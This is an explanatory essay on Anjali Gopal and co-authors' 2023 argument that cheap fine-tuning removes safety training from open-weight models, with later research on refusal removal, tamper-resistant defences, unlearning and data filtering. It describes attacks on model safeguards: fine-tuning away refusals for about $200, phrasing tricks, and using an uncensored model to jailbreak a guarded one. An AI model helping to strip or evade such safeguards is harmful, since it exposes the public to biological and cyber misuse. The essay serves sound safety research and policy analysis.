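# Anjali Gopal's argument that cheap fine-tuning undoes safeguards on open-weight models

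## The 2023 paper and its argument

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...?* is a preprint on AI and pandemic viruses that nine researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, posted in October 2023. Anjali Gopal is its first author. Large language models are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to answer questions and write, and their developers usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. Gopal and her co-authors argued that once a company publishes a model for download, other people can remove this protection cheaply (for about $200 in the case they studied), and the company cannot stop them. They concluded that publishing future, more capable models would spread help with biological weapons, whatever protections the developer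 had built in.

The preprint appeared during a dispute over how AI companies should share their models. Meta had published its Llama 2 models that July, while OpenAI let people use GPT-4 only through its own servers. Supporters of publication argued that it allowed outside scrutiny, sped up research and made power less concentrated in a few firms. Gopal and her co-authors accepted that openness has benefits but claimed that, for some future models, the misuse would outweigh them.

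### Weights, access and safety training

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it answers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This is done across a vast body of text. What the model learns about grammar, law or virology is spread through the weights, so there is no paragraph on viruses to find and delete. Llama-2-70B, the Meta model in the preprint, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

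An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open-source", although the training data and code may stay private. The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay private and users send questions to the developer's servers through a website or a programming interface (API). Hosting lets the developer screen questions and answers, close an account, correct a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

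Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such controls for the company's Claude models. Automated classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of potentially harmful information. In September 2025 Anthropic ran these classifiers only on the Claude Opus 4 family, the models it could not rule out as a meaningful help to an attacker. A separate team monitors all its models for signs of misuse and decides when to take action against users. The classifiers and the monitoring team are not part of the weights, so a person who downloaded a model's weights would have only the safeguards that training had put into them.

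The main safeguard is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. In another, an AI model does much of the judging, using a list of written principles. Both methods mostly affect which questions the model will answer, and have much less effect on what it has learnt. A model that declines a question about a toxin may still contain the relevant chemistry from textbooks in its training data.

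Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights much as the original training did, but it uses far less data and so costs a tiny fraction as much. The argument rests on the fact that safety training is itself a form of fine-tuning. After a developer has trained a model on examples of refusal, anyone else with the weights can fine-tune it again on examples of compliance.

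### Gopal and her co-authors

Gopal is a bioengineer with a background in pandemic preparedness. She has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and was a research scientist at MIT. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile, *Ms Anjali Gopal*, lists work on detecting new pandemics early by sequencing genetic material in wastewater, and on decontaminating protective equipment with ultraviolet light during the COVID-19 pandemic.

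She also worked with SecureBio, which builds tests of what language models can do in biology. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists the preprint among the organisation's publications, along with two 2024 works that Gopal co-wrote. One is the WMDP benchmark, which combines a test of models' hazardous knowledge with research on unlearning, or training meant to remove that knowledge. The other is a set of comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan called for rigorous evaluation of models before deployment and for know-your-customer standards. By July 2025 her affiliation had changed to Anthropic, according to the list of signatories to the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a call for safeguards organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

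Nine authors made the argument in the 2023 preprint, although people often cite it under Gopal's name. She is listed first among three equal first authors, with Nathan Helm-Burger and Lennart Justen. Those three and Kevin Esvelt, an associate professor at MIT, conceived the study. Gopal helped to organise the experiments, Helm-Burger did the tuning, and Esvelt wrote the first draft, which all nine edited. Several of them had a record of favouring openness. Esvelt had argued in print for open research on gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through wild populations), and he and colleagues had published open-source software for laboratory robots. The authors mention this record and write that they "profoundly regret these findings".

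### The three premises

The authors do not number their steps, but the argument comes down to three premises:

1. Anyone holding a model's weights can undo its safety training for little money.
2. After release, the developer can neither prevent this nor take the weights back.
3. Future models will be able to give serious help towards a biological weapon.

The conclusion is that releasing the weights of such models will spread that help, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" they are.

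Premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs. Even if fine-tuning were too hard for most people, a would-be attacker could use a model that someone more skilled had already tuned and posted. Gopal et al. started from such a model in their own experiment. They took Spicyboros, an "uncensored" variant of Llama-2-70B that an outside developer had put online, and tuned it further on virology papers to produce the "Spicy" model. They also observe that people had removed the safeguards from some open-weight models within days of release.

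The second premise is that a developer can neither prevent others from fine-tuning a model whose weights are public nor take those weights back. Gopal and coauthors state only the first half. They write that preventing fine-tuning becomes "near impossible" once code and weights are public, and their policy recommendations make the stronger claim that stopping third parties from removing safeguards is "not possible". They never use the word "recall", but a developer cannot take the weights back because every download is a complete working copy on a machine the developer does not control. No experiment in the preprint bears on either half, and the stronger claim rests on a citation.

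Premise 3 depends largely on what "serious help" means. The authors grant that a reader could have found the relevant facts online or in print. In their view, a language model adds the kind of help a tutor gives. It summarises papers, suggests what to search for, explains unfamiliar steps and helps a person judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. People already use language models for questions that a search engine could have answered, because one clear explanation is easier to use than twenty web pages. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior", the authors write, so a model might also draw in people who would otherwise have given up early or never have begun.

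They then argue that if an expert tutor in many fields would make well-meaning biologists more productive, it could presumably also guide someone who meant to cause a pandemic, and that the danger would grow with the tutor's expertise and creativity. This is a reasonable presumption, but only measurement can settle how much a model would help a novice, who lacks the laboratory, training and colleagues that a working biologist already has.

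The three premises, if granted, show only that dangerous help would spread. Whether a developer should therefore keep the weights private depends on weighing the harms against the benefits, which Gopal and the other authors do by comparison with nuclear power. They point out that societies do not give everyone access to reactors, even though open tinkering might plausibly improve the design. In their view, past some level of destructive power, wide access is not worth the predictable misuse. They thought that the models of 2023 had "arguably" not reached that level, and they stated without qualification that future ones would.

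The conclusion is also broader than the first premise. Premise 1 is about safety training, but the phrase "no matter how robustly safeguarded" covers every kind of safeguard, and some work quite differently. For instance, a developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is no refusal to remove. The conclusion holds in full only if all the safeguards that can be distributed with the weights can be removed about as easily as refusal.

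### Using a 2023 model to reason about later ones

The authors were worried about models that did not exist yet. If premise 2 is right, nobody can withdraw a model that proves dangerous after release, so they used Llama-2-70B as a stand-in instead of waiting. They compared the "Base" model, their name for Meta's safety-trained chat version, with the Spicy model. Participants at a hackathon questioned both while trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

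The future models they had in mind would have more reliable safeguards than Llama-2-70B and be more capable. The experiment simulates only the more reliable safeguards, so the effect of greater capability has to be extrapolated.

To simulate better safeguards, the organisers told participants to make their (pretended) malice obvious, although a real attacker would hide it. Safety training in 2023 was easy to get around. A person who posed as a student, or who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, could often get an answer from a model that would have refused the blunt version. If participants had been free to do this, the Base model might have helped them too, and the comparison would have shown little about fine-tuning. Even a mediocre safeguard tends to work when the user plainly states an intention to cause harm, and the Base model did typically refuse. In that narrow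 setting, it behaved as a much better safeguarded model might behave towards every dangerous request, disguised or not. The Spicy model answered many of the same kinds of prompt and gave some participants nearly all of the key information.

Using openly malicious requests is a clever way to imitate a safeguard that holds up against cunning questions, but it cannot imitate one that holds up against someone who changes the weights, because the safeguard in the experiment was still the ordinary safety training of 2023. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a model which refuses perfectly would be no safer after release, as long as its refusals come from the same sort of training. The experiment did not model a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

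The hackathon had no such stand-in for the capability of future models. It showed how a 2023 model helped and where it failed, but not what a later model would do. Gopal and her co-authors argue that AI was improving quickly and would probably keep improving, so a later model would do well at the tasks Llama-2-70B handled unevenly.

The evidence for the three premises is uneven. The authors tested the first directly, producing a working example and reporting its cost, but they used only one model. They inferred the second from how downloads work. The third matters most in any decision about a particular release, and in October 2023 it was still a projection.

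### The proposal for liability and insurance

Gopal and her co-authors also saw a liability gap in the AI Act, which the European Union was then negotiating. The draft had language that should have made whoever released a model liable for foreseeable harm from it. But if a terrorist caused a pandemic with the help of a modified model, they argued, liability would fall on the person who had modified and reposted it, who might well be anonymous, and the original developer would probably escape liability.

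They proposed making the developer liable instead for damage above a set threshold of deaths or economic loss, no matter who caused it. The precedent was again nuclear power, where a plant's owner is liable for any damage from it regardless of fault. The authors described their version as less severe because it would cover only foreseeable catastrophes and lawmakers could cap the damages. It would apply to developers who publish weights deliberately and to those who lose them by accident, to an insider or to a thief, which gives companies that offer only hosted access a reason to guard their servers.

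Insurance would be compulsory, with severe criminal penalties for going without. Premiums would depend on the model's biological capability, and developers would have an incentive to pay for thorough outside evaluations, since an insurer with less uncertainty can charge less. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to cover. The scheme is milder than the paper's general conclusion that avoiding the spread of weights appears "necessary – but not sufficient" to prevent mass harm, because it would let a developer publish any model that an insurer was willing to cover. The price would depend on premise 3, judged separately for each model.

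## How cheaply safety training can be removed

To support Premise 1, which is about price, Gopal and colleagues compare the cost of training Llama-2-70B with the cost of altering it afterwards. Meta reported that training took 1,720,320 hours on GPUs, the chips that run language models. Gopal and colleagues assumed that an individual would rent these chips in servers of eight, at $15 to $25 an hour per server. At those rates, the 215,040 server-hours would cost about $3.2 million to $5.4 million, which they give as "approximately $3-6 million". They put the cost of making Spicyboros at "a mere $200", so training cost roughly 16,000 to 27,000 times as much. Their own further tuning on virology papers cost about $20.

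Training the model also takes far more hardware than fine-tuning it. One rented server would need more than 24 years to train the model, and finishing within a month would take about 300 servers. The authors point out that securing so many chips at once is hard. Fine-tuning can be done on a single server, which at the same rates rents for 8 to 13 hours for $200, or about an hour for $20. Hobbyists who tuned Llama-2-70B for harmless purposes reported similar costs, from a few dollars to about $60.

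The ratio of Meta's training costs to the $200 cost of fine-tuning is less informative than it looks. It would rise if Meta had spent more on training, even if fine-tuning had become no easier. An attacker who can download the weights doesn't pay for that training, so only the $200 matters to their decision. The millions Meta spent do indicate how much a release gives away.

### What the $200 covers

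Gopal and colleagues give no source or breakdown for that figure. It probably refers to the cost of renting GPUs, which they discuss in the surrounding sentences. If so, it leaves out substantial other costs.

Someone had to prepare the training examples. The authors cite TheBloke's *Spicyboros 70B 2.2*, a page where a pseudonymous uploader offers compressed copies of the model and reproduces the notes of its developer, Jon Durbin. Durbin generated most of the examples with GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service. In the notes, he thanks the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for sponsoring the costs of building models and asks for donations towards the OpenAI and computing bills, but he does not give a total for this model. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), also say that building such examples takes "non-trivial effort".

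Failed runs also cost money, and the authors do not mention any. Running the finished model is a further expense. The smallest compressed copy that TheBloke recommends needs about 44 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary laptop has. The sum also leaves out skilled labour. The acknowledgements credit Helm-Burger with keeping the models running throughout the hackathon "on short notice with little backup".

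These omissions almost certainly do not weaken the premise, because an individual could still afford the work. Even if Spicyboros cost ten times the reported amount, the total would be $2,000. Later users, including Gopal's team, downloaded the finished model for free.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Removing safety training by fine-tuning is cheap mainly because it takes few examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Gopal and colleagues used for the virology tuning, reduces the cost further.

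Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every entry in such a matrix, W. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million entries. In a "rank-8" update, B has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so it can be added to W entry by entry. Training only has to find the entries of B and A, which number 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,072, about 0.2% as many as in W. The update is less flexible than changing W directly, because it can alter every entry but only in patterns that two such thin matrices can produce.

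### Where Spicyboros came from

In the abstract of the preprint's first version, Gopal and colleagues described the Spicy model as one "that we tuned to remove safeguards". But Durbin's work was the step that mattered for refusals, and Gopal's team did not separately measure the effect of their own virology tuning.

It is also doubtful that Durbin removed any safeguards. Meta published Llama 2 in two forms, a pretrained model that had learnt only to predict text and a chat model that had been further trained in conversation and refusal. (The paper calls the chat model "Base", though researchers usually use "base model" for the pretrained one.) Spicyboros is an example of undoing safety training only if Durbin started from the chat model, because the pretrained model had no safety training to undo.

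The 70-billion-weight Spicyboros was very probably built on the pretrained model, although this is an inference from a smaller version. In the notes on TheBloke's page, Durbin gives "llama-2" as the foundation of the series and does not name the chat version. A training record he posted under the username jondurbin for the 7-billion-weight Spicyboros lists the starting model as "llama-2-7b-hf", which in Meta's naming is the pretrained one. Durbin did build a later model on the chat version, according to the hosting company Featherless' description, *airoboros l2 c70b 3.1.2* (2023), but that model has an extra "c" in its name, which the 70-billion-weight Spicyboros does not.

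Durbin's examples fit that reading. There were about 43,000, and the largest labelled groups included coding, trivia and role-play. In the notes, Durbin also mentions some "de-alignment" data, meant to permit "less savory interactions". A collection like this teaches a text predictor to hold a conversation and follow instructions, which the chat model could already do.

So the $200 probably paid for an assistant that had never learnt to refuse, which shows that refusals can be avoided cheaply but not that they can be removed cheaply. The distinction hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a model the way Meta published Llama 2, because people can download the pretrained weights and the safety training in the chat version offers no protection. It matters a great deal to a developer who plans to publish only a safety-trained version and keep the pretrained one private. Durbin's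 method would not work without the pretrained weights, and Spicyboros is no evidence of how cheaply someone could remove the safety training from the published version.

The hackathon's Base and Spicy models were related, but they had learnt to converse from different examples, and neither was a modified version of the other. Some of the difference in how they behaved may have come from those examples.

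### Removing refusals from the chat model

The missing evidence comes from Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used a single GPU to fine-tune Meta's chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on synthetic examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Their total budget was under $200, which, unlike the figure for Spicyboros, explicitly covers both generating the examples and renting the GPU.

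Lermen and colleagues measured refusals on two sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, an existing set of 520, the unaltered chat models almost always refused, while the tuned 70-billion-weight model refused 5 times, or about 1%. They thought AdvBench had significant limitations, so they wrote a second set of 783 questions across seven categories of misuse. Meta's model refused 744 of those (95%) and the tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). They then added 103 questions about copyright, which their training examples had not covered. The tuned model's refusals rose only to 1.9% of the enlarged set, so the tuning had removed most refusals on copyright as well.

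When the researchers tried a simple phrasing trick on the unaltered chat models, the models still refused 35% to 55% of the AdvBench requests. With the same trick, the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-weight models refused none. In this case at least, access to the weights let an attacker remove refusals that the phrasing trick alone did not.

Careless fine-tuning can make a model less capable as well as more compliant, so Lermen and colleagues ran two standard tests on the 70-billion-weight model before and after the tuning. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. These gains are too small to mean much, but there was no sign of damage.

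This is good evidence for premise 1 in the form the argument needs, but it does not establish whether the model's answers were correct or of practical use to a criminal. The researchers counted an answer as a success when the model did not refuse. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and, for the largest model's answers on their own question set, also had a person read all 886. MMLU and HellaSwag do not test whether harmful answers are correct or useful either. The study shows that fine-tuning can remove safety training while preserving general ability. How much dangerous help the model can then give depends on its knowledge, which premise 3 covers.

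The researchers withheld the tuned weights, the examples and the exact method to avoid helping others misuse them. That makes the result harder for outsiders to check in detail, but other work supports it.

### What the other 2023 studies had already shown

Gopal and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 were online within two days of Meta's release. Making them did not take a research laboratory. The source they cite is a Reddit post whose title mentions "Llama-2 7B" but not the chat version, so this may be another case of someone starting from pretrained weights.

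In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang and colleagues studied how to remove safety training itself. Lermen and colleagues describe the results as similar to their own, but obtained with smaller models and "a very small dataset". If a small dataset is enough, preparing the examples, which the $200 for Spicyboros may not cover, need not take much effort.

Qi and colleagues went further in *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (2023). Lermen and colleagues report that Qi's team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adjust a hosted model without holding its weights, and found that a tiny set of examples was enough to break the model's safety training. The method also worked on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Qi's team found that even tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals, which suggests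 that refusal behavior is rather fragile.

The result from OpenAI's service shows that hosted models are exposed to the same attack as open-weight models when the company sells fine-tuning. But the company can inspect the examples that customers send and test the tuned model before switching it on.

Gopal and colleagues write that their results on cheaply removing safeguards "echo" earlier publications, including two on how easily people could make Llama-2-70B uncensored "for less catastrophic forms of misuse". These are an early account of Lermen and Ladish's work and the paper by Yang and colleagues, though the description fits the second less well if Yang's team worked on smaller models. Gopal's team added the link to pandemic viruses and to developers' liability.

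Lermen and colleagues observe that Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes the company's safety training and adversarial testing at length. It does not discuss the possibility that someone would deliberately remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### Costs and expectations since 2023

Developers and governments now discuss that possibility openly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists "safeguards can be removed" among the permanent consequences of publishing weights. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, it also released *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a study of what a hostile user might do with them. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and hosted models.

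The researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. This is much more ambitious than removing refusals. It is closer to the $20 virology tuning than to Spicyboros because the aim was to add skill, and it isn't safe to assume that it can be done for a few hundred dollars. Premise 1 covers only the cheaper task of removing refusals. An attacker who also has to teach the model biology would probably have to pay much more.

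The most recent published figure for removal alone is about $1,200. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives this as the cost of taking the "brakes" off GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Vonk is a blogger commenting on tests that Anthropic ran, so the figure deserves less confidence than Lermen's, which came from the people who did the work. The $1,200 is six times the 2023 figure, but the two do not show a trend, because the models differ and there is no reason to think that both sums cover the same expenses.

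The abilities of open-weight models have changed more than the price of removing their safeguards. Anthropic tested whether models could build a complete working attack from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. These results concern hacking and are not direct evidence about biological viruses. But they do mean that somebody can now spend about $1,200 to remove the safeguards from a model with abilities far beyond those of Llama-2-70B.

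An attacker may not even need to spend that much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of the tests, that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the comparison, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GLM-5.3 is also a poor guide to what removing a serious safeguard would cost, because its own safeguards were so weak.

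## Why a release cannot be recalled, and whether safeguards can be made to last

### What a developer can still do after release

Gopal and colleagues write that a well-behaved model should stay safe behind an API, where its developer can monitor its use, update it and stop others from modifying it. If all that fails, the developer can withdraw the model.

None of these measures affects a downloaded copy. The company can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants dangerous help will keep the old one. It can take the files off its website, but other people can still share their copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues), as quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the existing copies.

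Irreversibility also makes it harder to build safeguards that last. A company that hosts its model can answer a new attack with a new defence. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that some defences work while a customer is fine-tuning a model and others repair the model afterwards, and that both need a company in control of the process. A developer cannot add these defences to weights that people have already downloaded, so the original safeguards have to withstand attacks that people invent years later.

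Hosting is not complete protection either. Gopal and colleagues found that the Base model had the same abilities as the Spicy one, and that users could bring them out if they "laboriously jailbroke" it, which means getting around its refusals with carefully worded requests. One hackathon participant did so with advice from the Spicy model, which suggests that an open-weight model without safeguards can help people attack a guarded one. But the Base model ran without the screening that a hosted service can add, so a well-run service would probably be harder to jailbreak than the Base model was in the experiment.

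The weights of a hosted model can also leak, and a developer cannot recall a stolen copy any more than a published one. A thief might keep the weights private, which would limit the damage, or post them publicly.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

The phrase "no matter how robustly safeguarded" conflates two tasks that an attacker might face. Removing refusals only gives the attacker access to what the model learned in training. If the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data, the attacker would also have to train the model on it. The experiments on removing refusals show that removing them is cheap, but they don't show that this additional training would be.

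Gopal and colleagues did try to add knowledge with their $20 virology tuning, but they report that it did not appreciably improve the Spicy model's accuracy or capabilities. They added this statement in the second version of the preprint, in November 2023, after critics had objected that the dangerous information might have come from the virology papers, which anyone could read, and not from the language model.

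One of those critics, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, noted in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that the paper contains no experiment comparing the model before and after the virology tuning. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank volunteers for feasibility tests on "our earlier models", so they may have had an informal comparison. But they give no scores, so only their statement supports the null result.

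1a3orn then argued that the result undermines the paper's conclusion. If tuning a model on virology papers adds nothing, a developer could leave virology out of the original training and publish the weights safely, because nobody could add the knowledge later through such tuning.

The inference does not follow from this evidence. Llama-2-70B had very probably learned a good deal of virology in its original training. Brief fine-tuning may add little to a model that already has this knowledge but a great deal to one that lacks it. Testing 1a3orn's idea required models trained without the material, and several teams have since produced them.

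### Refusals designed to survive fine-tuning

Many researchers began by trying to make refusal harder to remove. Some train the model against simulated attacks, so that it learns to keep refusing after its weights have changed. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests, so that even a model that no longer refuses them produces nonsense. Inventors have often reported that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

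To compare defences on equal terms, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of one Llama 3 chat model that other teams had already hardened. For each model and attack, the researchers searched for the variant that most weakened the model's safeguards while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit, they could have counted a model as dangerous when the attack had only made it incoherent. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied in specific and convincing detail.

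Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The Llama 3 chat model scored 0.88 without any added defence. The best hardened version, which used a method called TAR, lowered this to about 0.76. But TAR had also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before any attack, a loss few developers would accept. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

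The team also built seven defences into three models. Four made almost no difference to the two safety-trained models. Another two wrecked the Llama models' general ability and still left them giving harmful answers once attacked. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, it lowered one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, however, neither of the two defences they tuned this way kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Size did not help either, since a 70-billion-weight Llama model, tested separately and without added defences, reached 0.93.

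These scores do not show that the answers were correct, and the larger models received fewer attacks. But the evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals now covers much more than the single model that Gopal and colleagues used in 2023.

### Unlearning

If a model that complies with harmful requests is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains, a developer might try to remove that knowledge before release. Gopal worked on this with Helm-Burger, Justen and Esvelt soon after the 2023 preprint. All four co-authored *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but not itself dangerous, so a low score suggests that a model lacks both.

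The paper also introduced an unlearning method called CUT. As a model reads text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. CUT trains the model so that hazardous text shifts these numbers in an unhelpful direction, while harmless text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The treated models did much worse on the WMDP questions and kept most of their general ability. Li and colleagues report that they could not recover the hazardous knowledge with cleverly worded prompts or from the model's internal numbers.

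Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models. A company could apply it before serving a model, and again after a customer had fine-tuned the model on something harmful. It could also keep an untreated version for approved virologists. All three uses require the company to hold the weights. Li and colleagues had little confidence in open-weight safeguards of this kind, and warned that even when a developer filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data, users may put it back by fine-tuning.

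Later work justified the caution. O'Brien and colleagues, citing many studies, write that people can consistently undo such techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. They also tested circuit breaking, a method that works much like CUT, and found that it quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on harmless text unrelated to biology. This is probably because the original training spread the biology through billions of weights, and the brief training used for unlearning mostly blocks access to that knowledge without erasing it.

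### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering avoids that problem because the model never learns the material. The filtering has to happen before the original training, so only the developer can do it, and fixing a mistake means training the model again.

In August 2025 Gopal, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote a study of filtering pretraining data, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The team used a small language model to score each training document for harmfulness, discarded the most harmful and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, filtering cut the model's above-chance accuracy by about a third, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The study left open how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning could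 restore.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the biology that WMDP covers. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version of the filter, a second program then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

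The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. On a hard version of the WMDP biology questions, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, they scored no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related biology text, and the models still resisted this training. Defences that developers add after training had failed more than ten times sooner.

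This gives 1a3orn some support. A model that starts without the knowledge is much harder to turn into a virologist than one that merely refuses. Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, went further in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that somebody able to run a hundred steps could run thousands for little more money.

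In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented chips and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The second figure may be too low, because O'Brien and colleagues report resistance up to 10,000 steps and do not report a full recovery at that point. But even if an attacker needed ten times as much training, the chips would cost only about $500.

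O'Brien and colleagues expected the training material to be the larger obstacle. They suggested that collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars, partly because WMDP had cost more than $200,000 to make. The comparison is weak because Li and colleagues report that figure as the cost of developing WMDP's questions, which experts wrote and checked, whereas an attacker could download published research papers for little or nothing. The better reason to expect difficulty is that the attacker has to know which papers matter, and a person who needs a tutor in virology may not.

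Filtering has another weakness that more careful filtering cannot fix. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the passage may hardly need the model. Gopal and colleagues would probably disagree, since they think the danger lies in a tutor that explains papers that are already public. The experiment does not settle this, because it tested whether a filtered model could find facts in a passage, which a non-expert could easily do, and not whether it could teach someone to use them.

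### Filtering in protein models

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning can restore filtered knowledge comes from biology-specific models. Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from sentences. The team included Lennart Justen, one of the three equal first authors of the 2023 preprint. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, making one version of each with viral proteins and one without, and then fine-tuned the filtered versions on the withheld proteins. They could tell when a filtered model had caught up by comparing it with its unfiltered version.

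The filter worked well at first. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and were scored on how closely their ranking matched laboratory results, with 1 for a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. The filter therefore limited the models' knowledge of viruses, more strongly in larger models, with almost no loss on other proteins.

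Fine-tuning then restored the largest model's ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins. The computing cost between $47 and $79, and the model became slightly worse on other proteins. 1a3orn's inference therefore fails for this kind of model, because training on the missing material restored the skill.

The cost rose with model size. The largest model had about 4.6 times as many weights as the next largest and cost 3 to 6 times as much to restore. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing in proportion to size, a model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 to restore, which would put off a casual user but not a determined group. That estimate is a long extrapolation from small models, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

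Their figures also leave out the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for proteins, since public databases hold most of the sequences. A language model, however, would need text that explains laboratory work, which may be harder to assemble. None of the tests measured whether a model could help anyone cause harm.

Other teams have found similar weaknesses. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on some of the missing genomes, and Maiwald and colleagues report that this improved some of the abilities that the omission was meant to limit. Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored. A study published by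 Scale Labs found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the filtered models already contained some of the sensitive information.

### A commercial example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Commercial developers have begun to withhold training material too, although the best-documented recent case concerns hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

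That is a small reduction. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. A developer can remove examples of attacks, but a model that understands software well can work out much of what is missing. Facts about a particular virus are probably easier to isolate, because they come from a small share of the training documents and a model cannot easily deduce them from other subjects.

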